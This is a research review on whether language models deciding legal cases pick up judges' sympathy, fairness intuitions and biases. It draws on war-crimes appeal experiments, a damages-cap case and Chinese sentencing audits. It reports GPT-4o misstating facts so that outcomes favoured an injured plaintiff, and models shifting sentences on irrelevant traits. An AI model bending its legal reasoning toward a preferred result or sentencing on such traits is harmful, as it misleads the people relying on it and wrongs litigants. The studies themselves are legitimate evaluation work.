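*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that settlement simply removes the clear cases. In its sample of 102,721 American civil cases, court records identified 34 percent as ending in settlement. Settlement was most common among cases of intermediate predictability.

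### Rulings that few people can find

Courts also leave many of their decisions out of the official reports. McAlister (2021), in *Missing Decisions*, reports that about 88 percent of federal appeals courts' merits decisions are "unpublished". Many of these still reach the commercial databases, but about 27 percent of roughly 34,000 decisions from one twelve-month period were missing from Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. The missing decisions appear to disproportionately involve people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens.

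One of them concerned Antonio Jones, a prisoner who alleged that an officer had pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in full restraints, shortly after knee surgery. In 2017 the appeals court let his claim against the officer go forward. Fewer than 5 percent of comparable prisoners' appeals nationwide ended in reversal that year. If sympathy helped Jones, a model trained without this ruling misses an example of its influence. Even when such rulings are available, a model may learn little from them. McAlister (2023) found that decisions in appeals without lawyers were more likely to be thinly reasoned.

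The missing rulings could, however, make extra-legal factors look stronger. McAlister quotes two legal scholars, Edwards and Livermore, who think leaving out unpublished decisions "almost surely skews results" towards finding more extra-legal influence. Unpublished decisions mostly resolve common disputes, where the law may leave little room for sympathy. If so, a model that learned mainly from published opinions would overestimate how often sympathy matters.

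### The record, the briefs and the judge's version of the facts

Published opinions come without the factual record and usually without all of the briefs. That is a serious gap if the sympathetic details appear only in those materials, as they did in the war crimes experiment. Some of this material survives in court files. Lera and colleagues used 835,190 filings and orders to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record before each outcome. They were right 61 percent of the time. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the strongest predictor.

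Facts and arguments help to predict outcomes even before a judge has written an opinion, though much of their predictive power must come from legal factors. A language model could learn these relationships only if its training corpus included both the court filings and the outcomes. The federal courts charge for access to many of these filings.

Opinions recite facts, but judges choose which ones to include. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach a judgment. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) reports that the facts in Swiss decisions also become more general and summarised at each level of appeal. Court clerks estimated that writing the facts took about 10 percent of drafting time, compared with 45 percent in criminal cases. If more drafting time produces more detail, a criminal judgment is more likely to mention a defendant's remorse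 than a contract appeal is to mention a widow's poverty.

As the invented appeals showed, a judge's choice of which facts to report can hide the influence of remorse or exaggerate it, so selective reporting doesn't consistently support the view that models learn only the official account of judging.

### Factors that writers name openly

Judges sometimes discuss the supposedly hidden factor in their opinions. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold a county liable after its social workers failed to protect a boy from his violent father. Chief Justice Rehnquist acknowledged in the majority opinion that judges feel a natural sympathy in such a case. Justice Blackmun dissented, calling for a sympathetic reading of the law and arguing that compassion has a place in judging.

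Judges also write more openly about policy than about sympathy. Posner and Saran mention earlier work in which fine-tuned models learned to separate formal reasoning in Supreme Court opinions from "grand reasoning", which takes account of political, social and economic factors. The models could not have learned this distinction if the justices had never written about such factors.

Realist commentary goes further and explicitly connects particular facts with particular outcomes, so it can matter more than its share of the corpus suggests. But a model may learn from it only how to describe judges, and from the majority opinion in *DeShaney* it would learn that a judge can feel sympathy and must set it aside. A model is more likely to know about a factor that texts name openly, but it won't necessarily act on that factor.

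### What each view predicts

Posner and Saran point out that realists and formalists agree when sympathy and precedent favour the same result. Researchers learn most from cases where sympathy and precedent conflict, as when precedent supports convicting a remorseful defendant. The table gives the predictions for a model that has learned from opinions like those in the invented appeals, where the judges mention remorse but never give it as a reason for their decisions.

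| What researchers do | If the model learned only the official account | If the model learned from traces in the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Add remorse to the facts and ask for a decision | The probability of affirming stays the same | The probability of affirming falls |
| Reverse the precedent | The decision usually changes | The decision often changes, but less reliably when remorse pulls the other way |
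| Fine-tune on more of these opinions | Remorse still has no effect | The effect of remorse grows |
| Delete remorse from the opinions, then fine-tune | The deletion makes no difference | The effect grows less, or not at all |
| Ask how real judges would decide | The model predicts that they follow precedent | The model predicts more reversals for remorseful defendants |

The first test is the easiest to run on a finished assistant, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If remorse has no effect, the model may never have learned the link, or post-training may have suppressed it. If remorse has an effect, the model may have learned the link from novels. The two fine-tuning tests address the disputed premise more directly, because they change what the opinions say and leave the rest of the model's training unchanged. Posner and Saran wrote that there was no evidence about how models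 with such training decide cases.

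## Whether sympathy and fairness sway a model asked to decide

To find out whether federal judges respond more to precedent or to a defendant's character, two other legal scholars designed the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o. Judges, law students and several language models have now decided the same appeal, so researchers can compare how much sympathy sways each.

### A war crimes appeal before 31 judges

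The appeal is based on the real case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer in the Army of Yugoslavia. He had supported the main Serb force in the country's civil war while it attacked Muslim civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting that force's crimes. In 2013 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes. The tribunal's decisions conflict on whether the law requires such proof, so the researchers could vary the precedent without making one up.

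In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 U.S. federal judges to affirm or reverse the conviction and briefly explain why. Each judge had an hour and a realistic file containing the trial judgment, a statement of agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision. For some judges, that decision was *Šainović* (2014), which favoured affirming because it held that specific direction is not necessary. For the others, it was *Vasiljević* (2004), which favoured reversing. Neither precedent was binding, but judges usually give such decisions weight.

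The defendant also varied. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The trial judgment was nearly the same for both men. Each judge saw only one of the four combinations of precedent and defendant.

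The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have more effect than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but not the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports "diametrically opposed results" from 91 students at elite American law schools who were given the same appeal. The students followed the precedent, and the defendant's character hardly affected them.

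### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and ran each of the four combinations 25 times. Each run used a different *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. The following affirmance rates are calculated from the GPT-4o results and the gaps between groups that they report.

| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
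|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent favours affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent favours affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic, precedent favours reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent favours reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o affirmed Horvat's conviction every time the precedent supported it, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. In the other three combinations of defendant and precedent, its affirmance rate was within 16 points of theirs.

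The judges' sympathy for Horvat also appears in only one row of the table. When the precedent favoured reversing, they treated the two defendants almost alike. The percentages in the first row are consistent with four of ten judges affirming. If four more had affirmed, the gap between the judges and GPT-4o would have shrunk from 60 points to 20. The judges were also more likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured reversing it, which neither realists nor formalists would predict. Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain this. The table includes corrections for three judges who voted to reverse but wrote reasons for affirming. With those corrections, the overall gap between the two defendants is 37 points.

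Posner and Saran also fitted a linear regression to estimate the chance of affirming based on the precedent and the defendant. In the equations below, R is 1 if the precedent favours reversing, U is 1 if the defendant is unsympathetic, and each is otherwise 0.

Judges: 0.50 + 0.15R + 0.35U

Students: 0.91 − 0.32R + 0.01U

GPT-4o: 1.01 − 0.22R − 0.06U

An unsympathetic defendant raises a judge's estimated chance of affirming by 35 percentage points but lowers GPT-4o's by 6. A precedent for reversing lowers GPT-4o's chance by 22 points and a student's by 32. It appears to raise a judge's by 15, though this could easily be random variation. GPT-4o differs significantly from the judges in its response to both factors, but not from the students (p = 0.29). The equations behind these estimates assume that sympathy has the same effect under either precedent, which is plainly wrong for the judges,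 but Posner and Saran reached the same conclusions with a version that drops this assumption.

These statistics treat 100 runs of one model somewhat like 100 people, a reading Posner and Saran warn against. A new seed produces another answer from the same model, much as one judge might answer differently on another day. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, though the overall pattern held. Running more seeds would give a more precise picture of GPT-4o on this appeal but no information about other models or other cases.

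GPT-4o's explanations were more legalistic than those of the judges or the students. They mentioned precedent 99 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for judges and 63 percent for students, and the statute 76 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for judges and 46 percent for students. They never mentioned policy, which came up in 16 percent of the judges' explanations and 63 percent of the students'. No explanation from GPT-4o, the judges or the students cited sympathy. A reader could not have told from the explanations alone that the defendant's character had influenced the judges but not GPT-4o.

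Horvat's remorse complicates the comparison. Posner and Saran concede that a judge could treat it as evidence that he had lacked a guilty state of mind during the war. If the judges did so, they were weighing evidence, though none of them wrote that they had treated his remorse this way.

GPT-4o affirmed 76 percent of the time when the precedent favoured reversing. The tendency of appeals courts to affirm may not be the only reason, because GPT-4o may also have learned the case law in training. The tribunal decided *Šainović* ten years after *Vasiljević*, and after it had overturned Perišić's conviction. If GPT-4o had learned about *Šainović*, that decision gave a legal reason to affirm even when the file contained only the older one. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o could not name the study their materials came from. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o was reproducing the published results,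 but it doesn't show what GPT-4o had learned about the tribunal's law.

### Prompts meant to draw out sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried several rewrites of the prompt to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges. They first asked it to estimate how many of 25 judges would affirm. GPT-4o answered 18 (72 percent) for three of the combinations and 17 (68 percent) for the fourth, whereas the real judges' rates had ranged from 40 to 100 percent. This prompt tested whether GPT-4o could predict the effect of sympathy on judges, and its estimates showed no sign of that effect. They didn't fit the official account of judging either, in which judges follow precedent. GPT-4o may have relied on the general tendency of appeals courts to affirm.

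Next, the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. Its explanations now mentioned Horvat's conduct after the war but dismissed it. In one, GPT-4o conceded that his reconciliation work "might evoke some degree of sympathy" but held that he was still culpable. The defendant's character still made no significant difference to its decisions. The average gap between GPT-4o and the judges did fall from 21 points to 18, the smallest for any prompt, but this was because GPT-4o stopped following precedent, which the judges had not followed either. Two other wordings, one of which asked GPT-4o to consider whether the defendant had expressed regret, did no better.

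GPT-4o could predict how unorthodox judges would rule, but it did not rule like them itself. Posner and Saran gave it "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. They asked how each judge would rule on Horvat's appeal when the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would be unable to decide. When they told it to decide the appeal itself under each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time. The failure of the realist prompt is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o had attached the label "legal realism" to the judge who could not decide.

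Instructions about judicial philosophy can change a model's decisions. In an experiment described in Lawfare, two AI systems upheld the precedents protecting abortion rights and allowing affirmative action when they were given no method of interpretation. When told to apply originalism, which reads the US Constitution according to its original meaning, both systems overruled those precedents. Originalism directs a judge to particular evidence and often to a particular result. Legal realism mainly describes how judges behave, so an instruction to act like a realist doesn't indicate which party should win.

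Posner and Saran report one success, which came when they asked GPT-4o to take the role of a legal scholar and say whether the trial court's decision was correct. It followed precedent more closely than before, and this time the defendant's character made a significant difference. They write that this brought GPT-4o closer to the judges "in a critical way". But by their description, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, while the judges had been more lenient towards him.

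Posner and Saran also call the effect on GPT-4o slightly stronger than the effect on the judges, citing p-values of 0.012 for GPT-4o and 0.025 for the judges. But a p-value depends on the number of decisions as well as the size of the effect, and it doesn't show the effect's direction. They recorded the effect as negative when a later model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Unless their text misstates the direction, the scholar prompt made GPT-4o respond to the defendant less like the judges did.

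In their last prompt, they told GPT-4o to imagine it was a subject in a social science experiment. The model again followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect.

### Newer models and longer files

Posner and Saran reran the appeal on GPT-4o and six other models, each at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. In 12 of the 14 reruns, the model's affirmance rates were closer on average to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were the runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

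Google's Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but far from both. Its rates differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60. A model that always followed precedent would differ from the judges by about 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed precedent almost every time.

Sympathy had an effect in four of the 14 reruns. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures. GPT-4.1 did so only at the higher temperature, where its rates differed from the judges' by an average of just 7 points. At the lower temperature, it also tended to decide against the precedent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at the lower temperature and showed no effect at the higher one. A modest change in randomness should not create or remove a stable response to sympathy, so only Llama 4 Scout seems to have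 one.

Even where models were lenient, their pattern differed from the judges'. In the models, sympathy mattered mostly when precedent favoured reversing, whereas the judges had shown leniency when precedent favoured affirming. Posner and Saran, who report this finding, suggest that a precedent for reversing gave the models "cover" for a lenient decision.

All four effects appeared among the eight reruns that used the complete file. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, more than the model could process at once. It received the agreed facts and the briefs word for word, and these contained the subtle cues about the defendant that Posner and Saran think the summaries probably removed. The summaries could still have mattered, for instance by making the legal issue stand out more. No model decided the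 appeal from both versions of the file, so nobody can separate the effect of the summaries from differences between the models.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal. Beatrice Parker had been severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

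The experiment varied three things. Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, whose looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where Parker and Rodgers both lived at the time. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and Parker and Rodgers both lived in the other state. The researchers also made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic, using details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

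The judges chose the legally correct state only 52 percent of the time, and Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy had influenced them. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the complete materials 200 times, and it chose the correct state every time. In half of these runs the law went against the more sympathetic party, so if sympathy ever changes GPT-5's choice on this file, it probably does so less than about 3 percent of the time. Telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, and that the researchers had deliberately specified the parties' sympathetic traits, made no difference.

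Like GPT-5, the judges were indifferent to sympathy. If sympathy for a party seldom affects judges in ordinary civil cases, opinions in those cases contain little trace of it for a model to learn. GPT-5's indifference would then match the judges' without showing whether models can pick up hidden factors.

The judges may have responded to a different kind of fairness. They applied the Kansas cap in 31 percent of cases, although the law required it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, whoever she was. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. But dislike of the cap can't explain every departure from the law. In South Dakota, 9 of 25 judges imposed the cap when the law pointed to Nebraska. Five of them wrongly treated the parties as living in different states because Rodgers had moved after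 the accident.

GPT-4o's mistakes fit the fairness explanation better than the judges' mistakes do. Posner and Saran had given it the same problem before GPT-5 came out, and it followed the law 90 percent of the time. All 21 of its errors came in the South Dakota cases where Parker and Rodgers had both lived in Kansas, and each error freed Parker from the cap. In 12 of them, GPT-4o made the same mistake about Rodgers's move. Rodgers had also moved in the cases where both had lived in Nebraska, but GPT-4o made no errors there. The mistake appeared only when it helped the injured plaintiff, which suggests a preferred outcome influenced the legal reasoning. Hutcheson described something similar when he wrote that he justified his hunches afterwards.

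GPT-4o was also more open about the cap than the judges. Seven of its 21 explanations mentioned that Nebraska had no cap, and one argued that this fitted the aim of compensating the victim. None of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice mentioned it.

This is the clearest sign in either experiment of a model acting on a fairness intuition. Courts that strike down caps publish their objections to them, so the model could have learned this intuition without picking up hidden traces. The intuition also might not count as an extra-legal factor. The South Dakota standard comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law, and Posner and Saran point out that the standard allows courts to consider which state's law is better. On their reading, some judges who departed from the expected answer may have been using discretion the law gave them.

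Two of Meta's models, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, also tended to avoid the cap. Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, as GPT-5 had, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 92 percent of the time. None of the eight models Posner and Saran tested showed a sympathy effect, although Llama 4 Scout had favoured the sympathetic defendant in the war crimes appeal. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both parties had lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. Its score of 50 percent was close to the judges' 52, but it had none of their reasons for departing from the law, so a similar error rate is poor evidence that a model decides as judges do.

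### Following the law or doing justice

Both of these experiments asked models to act as judges. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) also tested instructions that favour justice over law. Katz and Zamir ran six experiments with short case descriptions in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result, and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

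The people balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than the people. The same two kinds of prompt had not produced a sympathy effect when GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal, but Katz and Zamir had many more decisions and could more easily detect a small change.

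These results show that the models could work out what fairness required, but fairness affected their decisions only when the instructions called for it. A model that was just imitating judicial opinions should have mixed law and fairness roughly as judges do. The all-or-nothing pattern looks more like a result of post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions closely.

Fairness also had little influence on a model in a contract dispute. *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up their rights under a contract, or even shared a loss, when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

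Models may be less resistant when no rule fixes the answer. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to decide an employment discrimination case and set the compensation, changing only how prestigious the employer was. The models awarded 1.6 to 3 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with about 3 times in Liu's human benchmark. The evidence is weak because each figure averages about ten runs and the awards varied widely. A model might also have assumed that the prestigious company paid higher salaries, which would justify a larger award for lost pay. But a model setting an amount of money has more room to respond to such details than one that must choose between Kansas and Nebraska.

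Doubtful cases also leave more room for extra-legal factors. The realists' claims were mainly about such cases, whereas the car accident case was meant to have one correct answer. Models can be unstable when the law gives no clear answer. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models often reached different answers to hard legal questions from the same facts and law. Even a slight influence from an extra-legal factor could change the outcome in cases this close.

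Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 15 appeals of this kind, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal. Models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and other models acted as judges. Suttle and Lillis measured how far a decision depended on the quality of the advocate, how much of an argument's effect came from its legal content and how much from its rhetoric, and whether the order of the arguments mattered. They note that a good judge must be open to persuasion but should not decide a case on the skill of the advocates. Adding a sympathetic party to the same 15 appeals would test the realist claim more severely than the car accident did.

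### Which stage of training is responsible

All of these models had been through post-training, so Posner and Saran consider a second explanation alongside the official account of judging, that developers have built a "rule-of-law guardrail" into their models. When they asked GPT to decide a case unethically, it objected at length. It eventually agreed to play an "unethical judge", but surrounded its opinion with disclaimers. This shows that the model resists openly improper judging, but not whether it would resist quiet leniency towards a remorseful defendant.

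GPT-4o tended to avoid the damages cap and GPT-5 did not, but this contrast doesn't settle the question either. Post-training may have suppressed a fairness intuition that GPT-4o had learned from its training text. Or GPT-5 may have been better at working out that Rodgers's later move was irrelevant, and so could not use it as an excuse to avoid the cap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models Posner and Saran tested. They left GPT-5.2 out of the war crimes reruns because it would have needed summaries. The trend towards formalism may or may not continue in the models released since.

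To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could give the same appeal to a model that has only been pretrained and to the assistant built from it, then compare the probabilities of affirming and reversing that each version assigns after the facts. If Horvat's remorse lowered the probability of affirming only in the pretrained version, post-training would be the likely reason that remorse does not affect the assistant's decision. Llama 4 Scout would be a good place to start, because Meta has released both versions and the assistant favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures.

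## Whether models repeat the patterns of real sentences

Researchers can detect much smaller responses to facts that should make no difference when a language model chooses a prison sentence in months than when it chooses whether to affirm or reverse a conviction. Chinese law leaves a wide range for prison sentences, with a maximum of 15 years for a single crime and 25 years for several.

### 1,100 judgments, changed one fact at a time

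Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, gave this job to 16 models. They randomly drew 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments from an existing collection in which more than 40 legal experts had marked facts that might influence a sentence. They then chose 65 factors that should normally carry no legal weight. Some describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity and savings. Others describe when and where the crime happened, the people in court, or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The factors have 161 possible values in total. With one version of each judgment for each value, the dataset, called JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions.

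Chinese law makes some of these factors relevant in some cases. A defendant's job matters in a bribery case, so Hu and colleagues left out crimes committed in public office when they tested occupation. When they tested age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75, for whom the criminal law has special rules.

The prompt told each model to ignore its identity as an AI and act as a judge proficient in Chinese law. It gave the maximum sentences and instructed the model to assume that any sentencing factor the case did not mention, such as surrender or remorse, was absent. The model had to return the crime, the type of sentence and the number of months, without explanation.

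### From the defendant's savings to a coefficient

To test wealth, Hu and colleagues put one of two statements into each judgment: that the defendant had no savings, or that the defendant had a million yuan. A model received the two versions in separate queries and returned a sentence for each. The researchers then fitted a regression, which for this factor is

ln(months + 1) = γ + αT + β<sub>i</sub> + ε

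T is 1 if the defendant has no savings and 0 if the defendant has a million yuan. β<sub>i</sub> is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each judgment, which accounts for everything the two versions share, such as the crime and the injuries. γ is the same constant for all judgments, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient α measures how much the sentence changed, on average, when only the savings changed. The logarithm keeps a few very long sentences from dominating the result.

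For GLM-4, a Chinese model, α was −0.055. Since e<sup>−0.055</sup> is about 0.946, having no savings rather than a million yuan in the bank shortened the average sentence by about 5 percent, for example from 60 months to about 57. The reductions in individual cases may have been larger, because GLM-4 changed its answer in only 14 percent of judgments for a typical factor. If savings were typical, the sentences that did change fell by about a third on average.

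Hu and colleagues counted an effect as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time. They made 96 such comparisons for each model, so even a model with no biases should show about ten significant effects. To find out whether a model had too many, they calculated the probability of getting at least k by luck:

p = Σ C(96, j) × 0.1<sup>j</sup> × 0.9<sup>96−j</sup>, summed from j = k to j = 96

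C(96, j) is the number of ways to choose j comparisons out of 96. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, but they reuse the same judgments, so the probabilities are only approximate. LFM 40B, an American model, had 12 significant effects, and chance would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time. At the other extreme, Microsoft's Phi 4 responded significantly to 39 of the 65 factors.

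### How often the sentences changed, and how far they missed

Hu and colleagues ran 15 of the models at temperature zero, the least random setting. LFM 40B was the only model whose effects could plausibly be due to chance. Changing a single legally irrelevant fact altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of judgments on average, from 7.5 percent for GLM-4 Flash to 59 percent for LFM 40B. Some of these changes are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. The regression is better evidence of bias, since random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

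The models also matched real sentences poorly, missing by 65 months on average. The average error was 219 percent of the real sentence. An underestimate can't be more than 100 percent off, so an average that high means the models often imposed several times the real sentence. The prompt may have contributed. If a judge had reduced a sentence because the defendant surrendered, but the facts given to the model left out the surrender, the model was instructed to assume it hadn't happened.

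Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and none came out after January 2025. Among them, neither the newer nor the larger models were less biased.

### Whether the effects match those in real courts

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those that earlier studies found in real courts. They give two main examples. Models with a gender effect generally treated women more leniently. *Hukou*, the household registration that ties Chinese citizens to a place, tended to make the models' sentences harsher where it had an effect. Earlier research had found that courts also gave harsher sentences to migrants from the countryside to the cities.

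Their detailed results support neither example. The table uses those results to count the models with a significant effect in each direction. The results are incomplete for a few models.

| Change to the case | Models giving longer sentences | Models giving shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | 6 | 3 |
| Defendant is registered in another province | 2 | 2 |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | 2 | 6 |
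| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | 1 | 8 |
| Victim has no savings, not a million yuan | 2 | 6 |
| Presiding judge has no savings, not a million yuan | 6 | 3 |
| Defendant was under restrictions before trial | 8 | 1 |
| A higher court hears the case, not a primary court | 11 | 0 |

Most models that showed a gender effect were harsher on women, unless the results are mislabelled. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave women sentences about 11 percent longer. Hu and colleagues cite a study as evidence of leniency towards women, but it is a weak benchmark because it examined jurors in a child sexual abuse case, and Chinese judges may behave differently.

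The models split evenly on hukou, with effects between 1 and 2 percent. The statements compared local defendants with those from another province, without distinguishing rural from urban defendants. Three models gave sentences 1.5 to 2.7 percent shorter when the crime took place at 3 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. No theory of judging predicts that difference, so it gives a rough idea of how much a model may respond to an arbitrary statement, and the hukou effects are no larger.

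Ethnicity had bigger effects, of up to 13 percent. Hu and colleagues cite a study of ethnic discrimination in Chinese sentencing, but most of the models that responded to ethnicity gave minority defendants shorter sentences, whereas discrimination would ordinarily mean longer ones.

Sentences were shorter for defendants with no savings, and most models that showed an effect for poor victims also gave shorter sentences in those cases. A realist might see sympathy in the first result, but sympathy for a poor victim should make a sentence longer. The models may have treated wealth on either side as a hint that more money was at stake.

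### Effects that judgments could have taught, and effects they could not

The consistent effect of the higher court, which Hu and colleagues had anticipated, is better evidence that models learn patterns from legal text. More serious cases usually go to higher courts, so judgments from those courts tend to contain longer sentences, and a model may learn to predict longer sentences for higher courts. JudiFair changes only the name of the court and not the crime, yet all 11 models with a significant effect increased the sentence. Pretrial restrictions on the defendant probably work in a similar way, since courts and police have more reason to impose them on people suspected of serious crimes.

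Repayment played the same role in the invented appeals, where it predicted leniency without causing it. The result about higher courts shows that models act on a correlation that does not justify a longer sentence for the same crime, an ability the argument from prediction requires. It does not suggest that judges on higher courts are harsher people, or that models have picked up a hidden sympathy from judges. A model could also have learned the link between higher courts and longer sentences from statutes and textbooks that explain which courts try the gravest crimes.

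The models also responded to details about judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers that Hu and colleagues invented because real Chinese judgments leave them out. GLM-4 cut sentences by about 8 percent when the presiding judge was homosexual. A smaller LFM model cut them by 40 percent when the presiding judge had no savings. The sexual orientation of the defendant or victim, which judgments seldom record either, affected several models too. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the biases therefore need not come from judicial records. They could come from ordinary text, which contains plenty of stereotypes about gay people and poor people.

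These odd effects mean that a significant coefficient in this test is not enough to show that a model absorbed anything from judgments. If a model can respond this strongly to a judge's bank balance, its response to a defendant's sex may also have nothing to do with how Chinese judges treat women. The odd effects don't prove, however, that the other effects have the same source.

The models' harsh sentences also count against absorption. The typical sentence for a crime affects every judgment about that crime, so a model that had learned much from Chinese judgments should have come close to it. Household registration has a much weaker influence, so learning it would improve a model's predictions in training much less. It would be odd for a model to learn the direction of a bias from real sentences while getting their overall level wrong, though this is possible in principle.

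The country where a model was developed also made no clear difference. Chinese developers' models were probably trained on more Chinese legal text than American developers' models, and Chinese courts have had to publish most of their judgments online since 2014. If the biases came from those judgments, one might expect the Chinese models to show more of them. The lack of a clear difference is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the sample was small and few developers disclose their training data.

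### Accuracy and bias

Hu and colleagues found that models with smaller errors tended to have more biases (p = 0.004). They suggest that models become both more accurate and more biased when they learn the patterns in real judicial data. Absorption would produce this result, since a model that had learned judges' biases could predict their sentences better.

The correlation between average error and the number of biases, calculated from the published figures for each model, is −0.70. Much of it depends on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest average error (111 months) and the fewest biases. Without LFM 40B, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be chance with only 14 models left (p ≈ 0.14). The most accurate model, a version of DeepSeek R1, had fewer biases than average.

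Noise could also produce the correlation, even if the models learned nothing from judgments. A model that answers erratically will give sentences further from the real ones, and its random changes will make its systematic ones harder to detect. LFM 40B fits this description, and across the 15 models, those that changed their answers most often showed fewer biases (p = 0.013). When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the answers became more erratic and the number of detectable biases fell.

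Hu and colleagues compared the models with published studies, some of them from other countries. A more direct test would be to estimate how much a defendant's sex or ethnicity affected the real sentences in the same collection, after accounting for the crime, and then check whether each model's coefficients had the same signs and relative sizes.

### Audits in other places

In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) also found effects in unexpected directions. They wrote indictments in Polish for the theft of a smartphone from a shop, changing only the details of the accused, and asked three models for a verdict. Mixtral sentenced men to 8.9 months on average and women to 6.6, but the difference was not significant because its sentences varied so much, ranging from zero to 40 months for men accused of the same theft. The other two models showed no significant gender difference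 in prison terms either, though Llama 3.3 gave men longer suspended sentences.

Place of birth mattered more. Google's Gemma 2 sentenced women born in Warsaw to 4.5 months and women born in Middle Eastern or African cities to 2.4 months. This leniency towards women born abroad differs from the research on ethnicity that Struniawski and colleagues cite, which found harsher treatment of Black and Hispanic defendants in the United States. They nevertheless write that the disparities they found strongly align with those in the legal literature. They also found that Mixtral gave shorter sentences to thieves with a law degree than to those with a technical education. That fits earlier findings of leniency towards educated offenders, although it comes from a single model and a single invented crime.

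For bail, *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested models that process images as well as text, and compared their errors for Black and white men and women. All but one were right less than half the time. The models refused bail to most of the people who deserved it according to the real outcomes, whatever their race or sex, and their reported confidence was high in about 68 percent of those wrongful refusals. As with the Chinese sentences, the errors were mostly on the harsh side. If the models had absorbed judges' habits, their decisions should have been closer to the judges' own.

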